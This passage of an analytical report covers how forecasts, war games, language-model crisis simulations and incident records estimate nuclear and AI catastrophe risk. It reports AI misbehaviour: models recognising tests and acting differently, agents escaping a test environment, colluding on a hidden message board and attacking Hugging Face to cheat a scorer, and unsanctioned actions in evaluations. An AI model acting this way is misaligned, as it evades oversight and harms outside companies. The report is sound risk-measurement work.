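The participants also forecast events before 2030 and estimated how each would change the risk of catastrophe. In the table, "fighting" means more than 500 deaths in one calendar year.

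| Event before 2030 | Chance, experts | Effect on risk, experts | Chance, superforecasters | Effect on risk, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the United States | 5% | × 3.1 | 1.8% | × 2.8 |
| Fighting between Russia and another NATO member | 10% | × 3 | 5.5% | × 1.9 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | × 2.3 | 19% | × 1.9 |

Multiplying an event's chance by its effect on the risk gives the share of the total risk that lies in futures where the event happens. By the experts' median estimates, 58 per cent of the risk lies in futures where China invades Taiwan. That share would be 25 per cent if an invasion had no effect on the risk. However, the experts who chose to answer about China and the United States gave a median chance of only 15 per cent that conflict between the two countries would be the main cause of a catastrophe.

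These answers are compatible if an invasion would also raise the danger elsewhere, or would signal that the world had already become more dangerous. The question allowed for both because it was about what participants would believe on learning of the invasion, not what the invasion would cause. But the comparison combines medians from different people, and only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters gave usable answers on the effect of an invasion.

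For policies, the survey asked only about causal effects. The median expert estimated that a secure crisis communications network joining all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25 per cent, and that the risk would fall by 20 per cent if each state reviewed its safeguards against accidental or mistaken use. The superforecasters' figures were 15 and 10 per cent. Nobody can check these estimates directly, but the two groups agreed much more closely on which measures were best than on the size of the risk.

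### The dispute over London

In March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022) pooled eight forecasts of the chance that someone staying in London would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. The pooled estimate was 24 in a million, equivalent to losing about ten hours of life expectancy, and the group did not recommend leaving. J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist at the think tank New America, replied with an estimate about fifteen times higher.

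| Step | Forecasters | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.5 |
| London hit, given an exchange | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| Resident unable to leave in time | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Resident killed, given a strike | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| All steps together | 24 in a million | 370 in a million | 15 |

Scoblic reached the first figure by adding a step, a conventional war between Russia and NATO. He put the chance of such a war within a year at 5 per cent, and the chance that it would turn nuclear at 25 per cent. There is some historical evidence about the chance of a conventional war, because the two sides have confronted each other many times without fighting. He also objected to the forecasters' claim that new methods of de-escalation had made nuclear war less likely since the Cold War. Their example, the hotline, dates from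 1963, and most of the arms control treaties had since collapsed.

The largest disagreement was over whether a nuclear war could stay limited. Scoblic argued that giving a figure of 18 per cent meant confidently answering a question that strategists have disputed since the early Cold War. London also contains the political and military command centres that Russian doctrine treats as targets.

The forecasters replied that a hard question does not call for an answer near 50 per cent. They listed four possible outcomes: a single accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, and escalation to places like London. They argued that someone with no idea which was most likely should give each 25 per cent. Scoblic answered that anyone could divide containment into more outcomes, such as one battlefield or one region, and so make escalation look as unlikely as they wished. He is right, but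 the same objection applies to his own starting point of 50 per cent, which comes from dividing the possibilities into two.

Some of the gap came from a misunderstanding. Scoblic had taken the third step to mean escaping after nuclear war had begun in Europe, while the forecasters meant leaving at earlier warning signs. Once they cleared this up, he agreed that the chance of escape was higher than he had assumed.

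How the forecasts were pooled affected the estimate more than the argument about escalation did. The eight forecasters' individual answers ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 in a million. The published figure of 24 in a million excludes the highest and lowest answers. Including them lowers it almost eightfold, to 3.1 in a million.

Samotsvety's October update, which also covered London, put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16 per cent. Individual forecasts ranged from 0.5 to 42 per cent. No such attack happened, but that outcome was only 1.7 times as likely under the lowest forecast as under the highest.

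The update also included a check on the London figure. Multiplying the steps gave a 0.02 per cent chance of a strike, while asking directly about October gave 0.066 per cent. The multiplied figure should have been higher, because it allowed up to a month between steps. Nuño Sempere, a member of the group, considers a threefold gap fairly normal for events with a chance below 1 per cent.

### Wording, time frame and date

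Small changes in a question's wording can change the forecast substantially. In its October update, Samotsvety listed two questions from the prediction platform Metaculus with the same deadline, the start of 2024. Forecasters put the chance that a deliberate nuclear detonation would kill anyone at 7 per cent, and the chance that any detonation other than a test would do so at 12 per cent. Only the second question counts accidental explosions, but few people would think them nearly as likely as deliberate attacks during a war.

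Forecasters can also give similar probabilities for different death tolls when the probabilities should differ. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median chance of about 1.8 per cent, or 0.06 per cent a year, that nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least 10 per cent (some 800 million deaths) by 2050. Two years later, the superforecasters in the 2045 study gave 0.05 per cent a year for 10 million deaths, which must be at least as likely because any event that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million. The groups and dates were different, and the war in Ukraine may have seemed more dangerous in 2022, but it is hard to believe that either group was distinguishing carefully between the two death tolls.

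The Carnegie workshops counted any nuclear detonation outside a state's own territory as nuclear use, including a test over the open sea. Most participants considered a test or demonstration the most likely form of nuclear use, so their figures are not comparable with forecasts of a deadly attack. The workshops also set no deadline other than the end of the crisis. Some of the nuclear experts said that a one-year limit would hardly have changed their answers, because they expected a war to move quickly. The forecasters expected events to unfold more slowly and would have lowered their estimates with such a limit.

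Forecasts go out of date, sometimes very quickly. Samotsvety marked its October 2022 figures as somewhat outdated after 16 days. Yet in October 2026, a Lancet commission on threats to health still took its odds of extinction from the 2022 tournament, even though it named nuclear war as one of two dangers that could end humanity this century (Anderson, 2026, *Is The World Ending?*).

### Whether forecasting skill carries over

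Superforecasters earned their reputation in tournaments between 2011 and 2015, where they outperformed experts and intelligence analysts on questions about elections, conflicts and epidemics. According to Williams and colleagues, most of the evidence that some people forecast consistently well comes from questions that resolved within one to six months. A forecast of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 involves a far rarer event and a distant deadline.

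Some forecasting skill should transfer to rare events, because good forecasters define the event, look for a base rate and keep their answers consistent, which helps with rare events too. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found in 2018 that rounding forecasters' numbers into broad ranges made them less accurate, so fine distinctions between probabilities carry information. But nobody has shown that they do for chances well below 1 per cent, where forecasters get almost no feedback. The Carnegie researchers recommend giving nuclear forecasts to one significant figure at most.

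Habits that work on ordinary questions may mislead forecasters here. A forecaster who usually bets on the status quo will be right most of the time but miss most disasters. One of the Samotsvety forecasters recalled that superforecasters who misjudged the chance of Russia's invasion of Ukraine had relied too much on certain base rates and underestimated Putin's appetite for risk. Another cited a rule of thumb against giving a probability below 5 per cent when a decision depends on one person. Applied to every leader with nuclear weapons every month, that rule would imply a nuclear war within a few years, so it can't be right in general.

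Expert forecasts may be skewed upward because people who worry about nuclear war are more likely to make a career of studying it. Brookings commentators also suspect that some of the figures published in 2022, which ran from 10 to 25 per cent, were inflated to create urgency. Experts may also be unable to give a number. The nuclear scholar James Acton, whom Scoblic quotes, believes in probabilistic forecasting but considers nuclear use "so uncertain, I can't even estimate the order of magnitude".

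The fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters in the 2045 study seems to come from how they turn similar beliefs about nuclear strategy into a probability, a skill nobody has been able to test on nuclear war. When asked whether deterrence is fragile and whether a nuclear strike would lead to retaliation, the two groups chose the same statements in statistically indistinguishable proportions.

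Some of the study's shorter-term questions will be resolved in 2026 and 2030, and the results will show which group is better at forecasting wars and the spread of nuclear weapons. The main question will provide much less evidence. If no catastrophe occurs by 2045, that outcome will favour the superforecasters' estimate of 1 per cent over the experts' 5 per cent by a factor of only 1.04.

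## War games, simulated crises and repeated tests

Forecasters have too few nuclear wars to learn from, but researchers can stage a crisis and record what the players do. In a war game, people play the leaders of each side, and umpires decide what follows from their moves. Organisers of the older games seldom repeated the same scenario from the same starting position, so those games provide few estimates of how often crises escalate.

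### Human players

The Pentagon held one of the largest games, Proud Prophet, in 1983. The idea came from Thomas Schelling, according to the US Army War College's War Room. Schelling had wanted to run a superpower crisis game during the Kennedy presidency, but Robert McNamara opposed it. In November 1981 Schelling discussed the idea with a later defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. The game was meant to test existing war plans, especially those for defending NATO, under the stress of a crisis. The political scientist Paul Bracken later wrote that the American side tried limited nuclear strikes to make the Soviet side back down, and that this led to an all-out exchange with half a billion dead.

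Americans played the Soviet leaders, so the outcome reflects the response that informed Americans expected from the Soviets. A single game can reveal a flaw in a plan, but it gives almost no information about how often the plan would fail.

Players in other games were more cautious. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied declassified records of Cold War games in which senior US officials faced a possible nuclear war. They generally decided against nuclear attacks, partly for fear of retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. Proud Prophet tested plans that relied on nuclear weapons to save NATO from defeat, which may explain part of the difference. Knowing that nobody will die may also make players bolder, although being watched by colleagues may make them more careful.

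The format of a game matters too. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), John Emery's study of games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, compares face-to-face play with the computer-based games that came soon after. Emery found that heavily automated games were more likely to lead to nuclear use, possibly because players felt the weight of their decisions less.

Repeating a game gives a rate of escalation, though usually a rough one. *Confronting Armageddon* (2024) describes a series of games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. According to the blog post *Nuclear War Games* (2024), the researchers ran the game 15 times, and three runs (20 per cent) ended in general nuclear war. Even if every run had the same chance of ending that way, the 95 per cent interval for that chance is 4 to 48 per cent. The games left out ethics and wider political considerations, either of which might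 have restrained the players.

To find out what causes escalation, researchers need many teams to play versions of a war game that differ in one respect. An experiment of this kind involved 580 players between 2018 and 2020. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system had a cyber weakness, some learned that they could hack into the enemy's system, and others learned both or neither. Confidence in their own cyber weapon was more dangerous than fear of a weakness, because it encouraged teams to attack the enemy's nuclear forces, while fear gave them no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first.

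### Survey experiments

Surveys can reach far more people than war games. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino showed Americans a mock news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria that the United States could destroy with either conventional or nuclear missiles. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the researchers varied the chance for the conventional one. When both had a 90 per cent chance, about 19 per cent of people preferred the nuclear strike. That rose to about 39 per cent when the conventional strike's chance was 70 per cent, and to about half when it was 45 per cent.

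In 2017 Sagan and Valentino asked survey respondents about a hypothetical war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would avoid an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. About 60 per cent approved of the strike, whether it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians or two million.

In a follow-up study, Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells (2021) found that support for nuclear strikes fell when respondents read vivid information about what a strike does. Another, by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), found considerable support for nuclear strikes in Britain, France and Israel too, so such support is not unique to Americans.

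The public seems much more willing than Pauly's officials to use nuclear weapons, but the two groups faced different choices. The survey respondents read about enemies that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, knew the exact odds of success, and answered alone within minutes. The officials had to consider a nuclear-armed opponent and justify themselves to colleagues. The officials are also closer to the people who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons* makes this point about surveys of the public.

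Press, Sagan and Valentino assigned the versions at random, so their experiment is good evidence that a less reliable conventional option raises support for a nuclear one. This fits the officials' belief that conventional weapons would work better. But 50 per cent support for a strike does not mean a 50 per cent chance that a president would order it.

### Crises played by language models

Researchers can now run many more games by using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as the players. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of one model governed eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. They chose from 27 kinds of action, from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences.

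The researchers tested five models from three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models showed sudden escalation that was hard to predict, and most escalated even from the neutral start, but nuclear use was rare. The researchers cautioned that their instructions to the models probably affected the results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) supports that caution by showing that two simple, non-technical changes to an existing game of this type substantially reduced escalation.

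Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found far more nuclear use with three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players led rival nuclear powers through a crisis. A turn worked as follows:

1. Each player assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move.
2. Each announced an intended action and then chose a real one, which could be different. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities, and neither player could see the other's choice.
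3. The player that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap.
4. Any action from nuclear signalling upwards had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which raised it by one to three steps.
5. A player with a large enough territorial lead won outright. Otherwise play continued to a turn limit.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played against itself, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

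| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached strategic war twice, both times because the accident rule raised a less extreme choice to the top of the scale. Gemini deliberately chose strategic war once. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

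A much larger test produced less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Almost all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of answers.

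Part of this gap arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns with two players. If each choice had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of being nuclear use, 46 per cent of 16-turn games, with 32 choices each, would include it. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as the rules, the scenarios and the way players react to each other.

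### Why 95 per cent is not a forecast

The historical record rules out a 95 per cent chance that a real nuclear crisis leads to nuclear use. If each of the 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001 had carried that chance, the probability that none led to nuclear use would have been about one in 10^26. Payne suggests that survivorship bias may make the taboo on nuclear use look stronger than it is, but that bias is very unlikely to explain why the record contains no tactical strikes in these crises.

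Several features of the game encouraged nuclear use. The player that escalated further gained ground. A threat to destroy cities counted for no more than an ordinary nuclear threat until somebody had used a tactical nuclear weapon, so a player that wanted its largest threats to count had a reason to use one first. The instructions for one scenario included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action". Some of the nuclear use may also have been accidental, since an accident could turn a nuclear threat into a strike.

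Designers who want to study nuclear use also choose situations where it is likely. *Politically Unthinkable* asks why nuclear use occurs in scenarios but not in practice, and argues that scenarios should include the political difficulty of using nuclear weapons. Even a perfectly realistic game would give only the probability of nuclear use in a given crisis, not how often such crises occur.

Comparisons within a game are more informative because the same rules apply to both sides. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a scenario deadline, but in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that testing a model without time pressure can fail to show how it behaves under time pressure.

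The cause is less certain. The games with deadlines also had different stories, including an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the rest of the scenarios. Territory at the deadline decided the winner, so a losing player had little reason to hold back on the last turn.

In some comparisons, Jensen and colleagues changed only the country the model was advising. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This might reflect a bias or a reasonable view of North Korea's position, and the experiment cannot show which. They also describe work by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who gave national-security experts and language models the same US–China game, without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than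 the experts. Comparing Payne's 95 per cent with the restraint of Pauly's officials gives much weaker evidence of such a difference, because the models and the officials played different games.

### Running the same system thousands of times

A language model is a doubtful substitute for leaders such as Kennedy or Khrushchev. But to learn what an AI system itself will do, testers can run the actual system and restart it from the same point as often as they like, which nobody can do with a government.

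Repetition is necessary because the answers vary. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Testers can also measure a rate for longer tasks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of one security test, or 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 10 to 36. A hundred times as many runs would narrow the interval to about one percentage point either side.

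Rare failures are harder to measure. By the rule of three, 1,000 queries without a failure show only that the average failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, which would still allow 3,000 failures in a million queries. A model's output is partly random, so a query that gets a safe answer on one try might get a dangerous one on the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from each query by measuring its chance of producing a bad answer, which they call its elicitation probability, p.

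Their method uses the riskiest queries in a small sample to predict the riskiest in a much larger one:

1. Measure p for each test query. For a specific sentence or keyword, researchers can calculate p from the model's own output probabilities. Otherwise they sample many answers and count.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the fraction of queries that score at least ψ. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
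4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use. The predicted score of the riskiest query in n is ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and its elicitation probability is p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

The last two steps mean that −ln p(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one in a million chance of a bad answer (10^−6), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. Each further tenfold increase in n shrinks it by another third, so the chance is about 10^−2.7, or one in 460, for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about one in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000. The test sample could easily contain no bad answers.

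A developer may care more about the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Small chances add up over queries as they do over years. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 99 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86 per cent of forecasts. Across all their tests of this kind, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and some of the misses were very large. The method underestimated the probability 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could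 persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether different background instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts from a small sample of instructions were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points on questions where no instruction in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. They warn that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behavior in more open-ended situations.

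Unlike any estimate of nuclear war, these forecasts could be checked, because the researchers could run the larger sample. But their checks covered samples at most about a thousand times larger than the test. Safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day. Extrapolating to billions of queries carries the same danger as extending a curve of past attacks or wars beyond the data.

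### When use differs from the test

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ. If one real query in 1,000 were of a type that the testers never thought of, and the model failed on 1 per cent of those, a billion queries would produce 10,000 failures that no number of repetitions of the original test would reveal. People who want a harmful answer also change their questions when the first attempts fail, but the queries in the experiment did not change in this way.

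Test results for one model may also not hold for its successor. Older tests still have some value, because Payne noticed similarities between his models and earlier models from the same companies that had played a different game. But one limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which would bias the measured rate, and more runs would not remove that bias. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied simple statistical classifiers to the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3. The classifiers could distinguish test prompts from real ones, and correctly identified existing safety tests as tests. The model's internal activity therefore contained information about whether a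 prompt was a test, but this does not show that the model acted on it.

Newer models often recognise tests but seldom mention it. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed this in 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

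A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. In its own audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for cases in which awareness of a test affected a substantive choice, and found them in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic published little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

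The effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the runs it classifies as real and 0.1 per cent of those it classifies as possible tests. If it classifies 96 per cent of test runs but only 10 per cent of real runs as possible tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 0.3 per cent, while the rate in real use will be about 4.5 per cent. Thousands of test runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The rates in this example are invented, and a model that behaved the same in both situations would cause no such error.

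More realistic tests can reduce the problem. In April 2026, researchers described a simulated workplace for coding agents that none of the models they tried could reliably distinguish from real use. Tests for catastrophic behaviour are harder to make realistic, because AI agents seldom have a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so an apparent opportunity is good evidence of a test.

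## Records of AI incidents and near misses

Incidents in ordinary use avoid part of this problem, because nobody staged them. Several organisations now record them, but search in different places and use different definitions. Their counts of AI agents overstepping their instructions range from 44 to tens of thousands.

### What each record counts

The AI Incident Database is a public, numbered list of alleged harms and near harms involving AI systems, drawn heavily from news reports. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers 148 incidents added to it between May and July 2026, one of which, a wrongful arrest, dates from 2021. Scams and impersonation account for 27 of the incidents, and agents, cybersecurity and related misuse for only 11. At least 15 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, because Atherton noticed AI-generated videos around an election there and searched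 the local press for earlier cases. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often incidents occur.

Entries vary widely in how much harm they cover. One batch includes both a fraudulent request for a vet's fee for one missing dog and the chat service Discord's wrongful ban of more than 8,000 users, each counted as one incident.

The Loss of Control Observatory collects what users post on X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs it, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe the method:

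1. Software searches for posts that mention an AI system together with misbehaviour or alarm, and that include an image or a shared conversation. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 it found 3.4 million.
2. A cheap language model discards those that are clearly about something else, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scores the rest from 0 to 9 for evidence that an AI system acted against its user's or developer's intentions, or hid what it was doing. Its instructions are to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
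4. The researchers merge duplicates and leave out experiments. That left 698 incidents.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the cut-off, so raising it by one point would have left 182. No incident scored 9, and the only one that scored 8 involved an agent that published a blog post attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Most of the cases in 2026 came from software developers, according to Eastern Eye. The observatory can count only incidents that someone notices and posts about, so the true number is probably much higher.

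METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a stricter definition. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. By contrast, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in September 2026. These include failed attempts and tests in which the companies tried to provoke misbehaviour, and most are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

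### The attack on Hugging Face

The most closely studied incident of 2026 began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but some got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. No human had told them to attack. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and they were looking for a way to cheat the automated scorer.

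The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says OpenAI customers' data was unaffected. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know what the agent's use of the board meant. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after activity on the message board peaked, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July.

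METR's figures are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, their data missed a small part of the activity, and they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Neither the AI Incident Database's summer batch nor the observatory's method covers this attack well. Atherton's list closed before the editors had processed several agent incidents from late July, and the observatory leaves out anything it classes as an experiment.

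### Precedent, near miss or neither

A first-of-kind incident is one with at most one earlier case of its type. The attack qualifies if the type is "hundreds of AI agents jointly attack an outside company", but not if the type is "an AI agent enters a real company's systems during a test", because there were earlier cases that the public didn't yet know about.

In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the hacking exercise involved a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and that the model had internet access by mistake. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases. Irregular, the firm running the exercise, confirmed that the same security issues had led to similar incidents with other developers' models. An analyst could therefore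 count one incident per company, one per developer, or a single incident for the faulty test set-up. Google said it had not disclosed the incidents earlier because it regarded them as mistaken identity rather than misalignment (Bot Mutiny, *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test*, 2026).

An analyst who defines a class of incident after seeing one will tend to overestimate its rate. Suppose there are 50 conceivable kinds of unprecedented AI incident, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of happening in a given year. The chance that at least one of them happens that year is 64 per cent, so an unprecedented incident of some kind would be unsurprising. If the analyst then defines a class around the kind that occurred and counts one event in two years, the Jeffreys estimate is 1.5/2, or 0.75 a year, almost 40 times too high. The analyst can avoid this error by fixing the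 classes in advance or by counting unprecedented incidents of every kind together, though the second method gives only their overall rate.

Whether the attack was a near miss depends on which catastrophe the analyst is considering. It was a near miss for serious damage to Hugging Face, because the agents gained extensive access to the company's systems but took little.

The incident is mixed evidence about the risk of a lasting loss of human control over AI agents. The agents escaped confinement, cooperated and attacked outsiders, all of which such a catastrophe might involve. OpenAI's safeguards did not stop the attack, which wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended then. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and a lasting loss of control would also require agents that kept going after people tried to stop them. The incident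 tested this only by accident, when OpenAI wiped a message board in early July without understanding its significance and agents set up another by 8 July.

The test also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In a later evaluation, the company found that its standard ChatGPT set-up could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI see the attack as a one-off for reasons like this, but the company calls it a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, thinks this warning "might be the last one we get".

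*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the security think tank IST, rates this attack and two other incidents at Level 2 on IST's scale of loss-of-control risk. These levels can rank incidents, but they aren't probabilities. To score the attack the way American regulators score reactor incidents, an analyst would need a model of the steps that remained between it and a catastrophe.

### When reports double

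In July 2026 the observatory logged 306 cases, compared with 158 in June. The exact figures come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). Whether AI agents became more dangerous in July depends on two quantities that nobody outside the companies can observe directly:

reports = tasks × incidents per task × share of incidents reported

The table shows what the rise from 158 to 306 would mean under different assumptions.

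| Number of tasks | Share of incidents reported | Implied incidents per task |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | × 1.94 |
| Up 10% | Unchanged | × 1.76 |
| Doubled | Unchanged | × 0.97 |
| Doubled | Up by half | × 0.65 |
| Doubled | Halved | × 1.94 |

If incident reports nearly doubled from June to July, but people gave agents twice as many tasks and reported the same share of incidents, then the number of incidents nearly doubled while the rate per task fell slightly. Someone deciding whether to use an agent needs the rate per task, while a government preparing for emergencies needs the total.

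The share of incidents that people report can change quickly. News of the Hugging Face attack broke in the second half of July and may have prompted users to post incidents they would otherwise have ignored. Companies' own counts can change for the same reason. When OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, it also introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*), which should raise its count even if its models behave no worse.

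Wider definitions also raise counts. Incident 1697 in the AI Incident Database concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman. This is a person's misuse of technology and is not evidence about whether AI systems follow instructions. In the observatory's data up to March, moving the cut-off from 6 to 5 would nearly quadruple the count with no change in the underlying events.

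Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to allow for growing attention. Their monthly count rose 4.9-fold between the first and last months of their data, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold. Adjusting for the growth in posts leaves a 2.9-fold rise unexplained. But the number of posts measures how much people talk about AI misbehaviour, so this adjustment doesn't account for wider use of agents. Companies released several popular agents during those months, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate wider use from a greater tendency to misbehave.

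The choice of starting month also affects the apparent trend. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presents July as a record. But the earlier study recorded 319 incidents in its last month, a 32-day period, or 10.0 a day, compared with 306 in July, or 9.9 a day. If the method stayed the same, the near doubling in July mostly reversed an earlier fall.

### Which denominators exist

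Calculating a rate requires a measure of exposure, and AI companies have the best measures because they know how many runs their agents make. They publish some rates from tests. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs on one kind of task, though the model could not complete these tasks without escaping. Mills's sources say that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If 30,000 episodes were problematic, the rate would be 10 per cent for 300,000 runs but 1 per cent for three million.

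METR reports that about 700 out of tens of thousands of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. That is between 0.7 and 3.5 per cent. The agents recruited and influenced each other, so this rate isn't an estimate of how often a single agent would attack a company, and the 700 may be better counted as one event, like the three reactors at Fukushima. The rate also can't be applied to products, because the test lacked their safeguards.

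Outsiders have to rely on substitutes such as the OECD's monitor, which uses software to find AI incidents in the news and had logged about 18,700 incidents and hazards by late 2026. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more coverage. That share depends on what else journalists write about, so a month full of product launches would lower it. The monitor's entries are also a poor unit for estimating the chance of escalation, because a single entry can cover many incidents. For example, the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is one entry that covers the observatory's whole July total.

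Robotaxis are the exception, because operators such as Waymo publish the miles their cars drive, so anyone can calculate crashes per million miles. For general-purpose agents, Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that calculating a true rate would require knowing the number of interactions in which a model could have misbehaved but did not. Even a developer with complete logs would have to decide which tasks gave its agent a chance to misbehave.

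### What the law makes reportable

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report some incidents, which could make the records less dependent on journalists and volunteers.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
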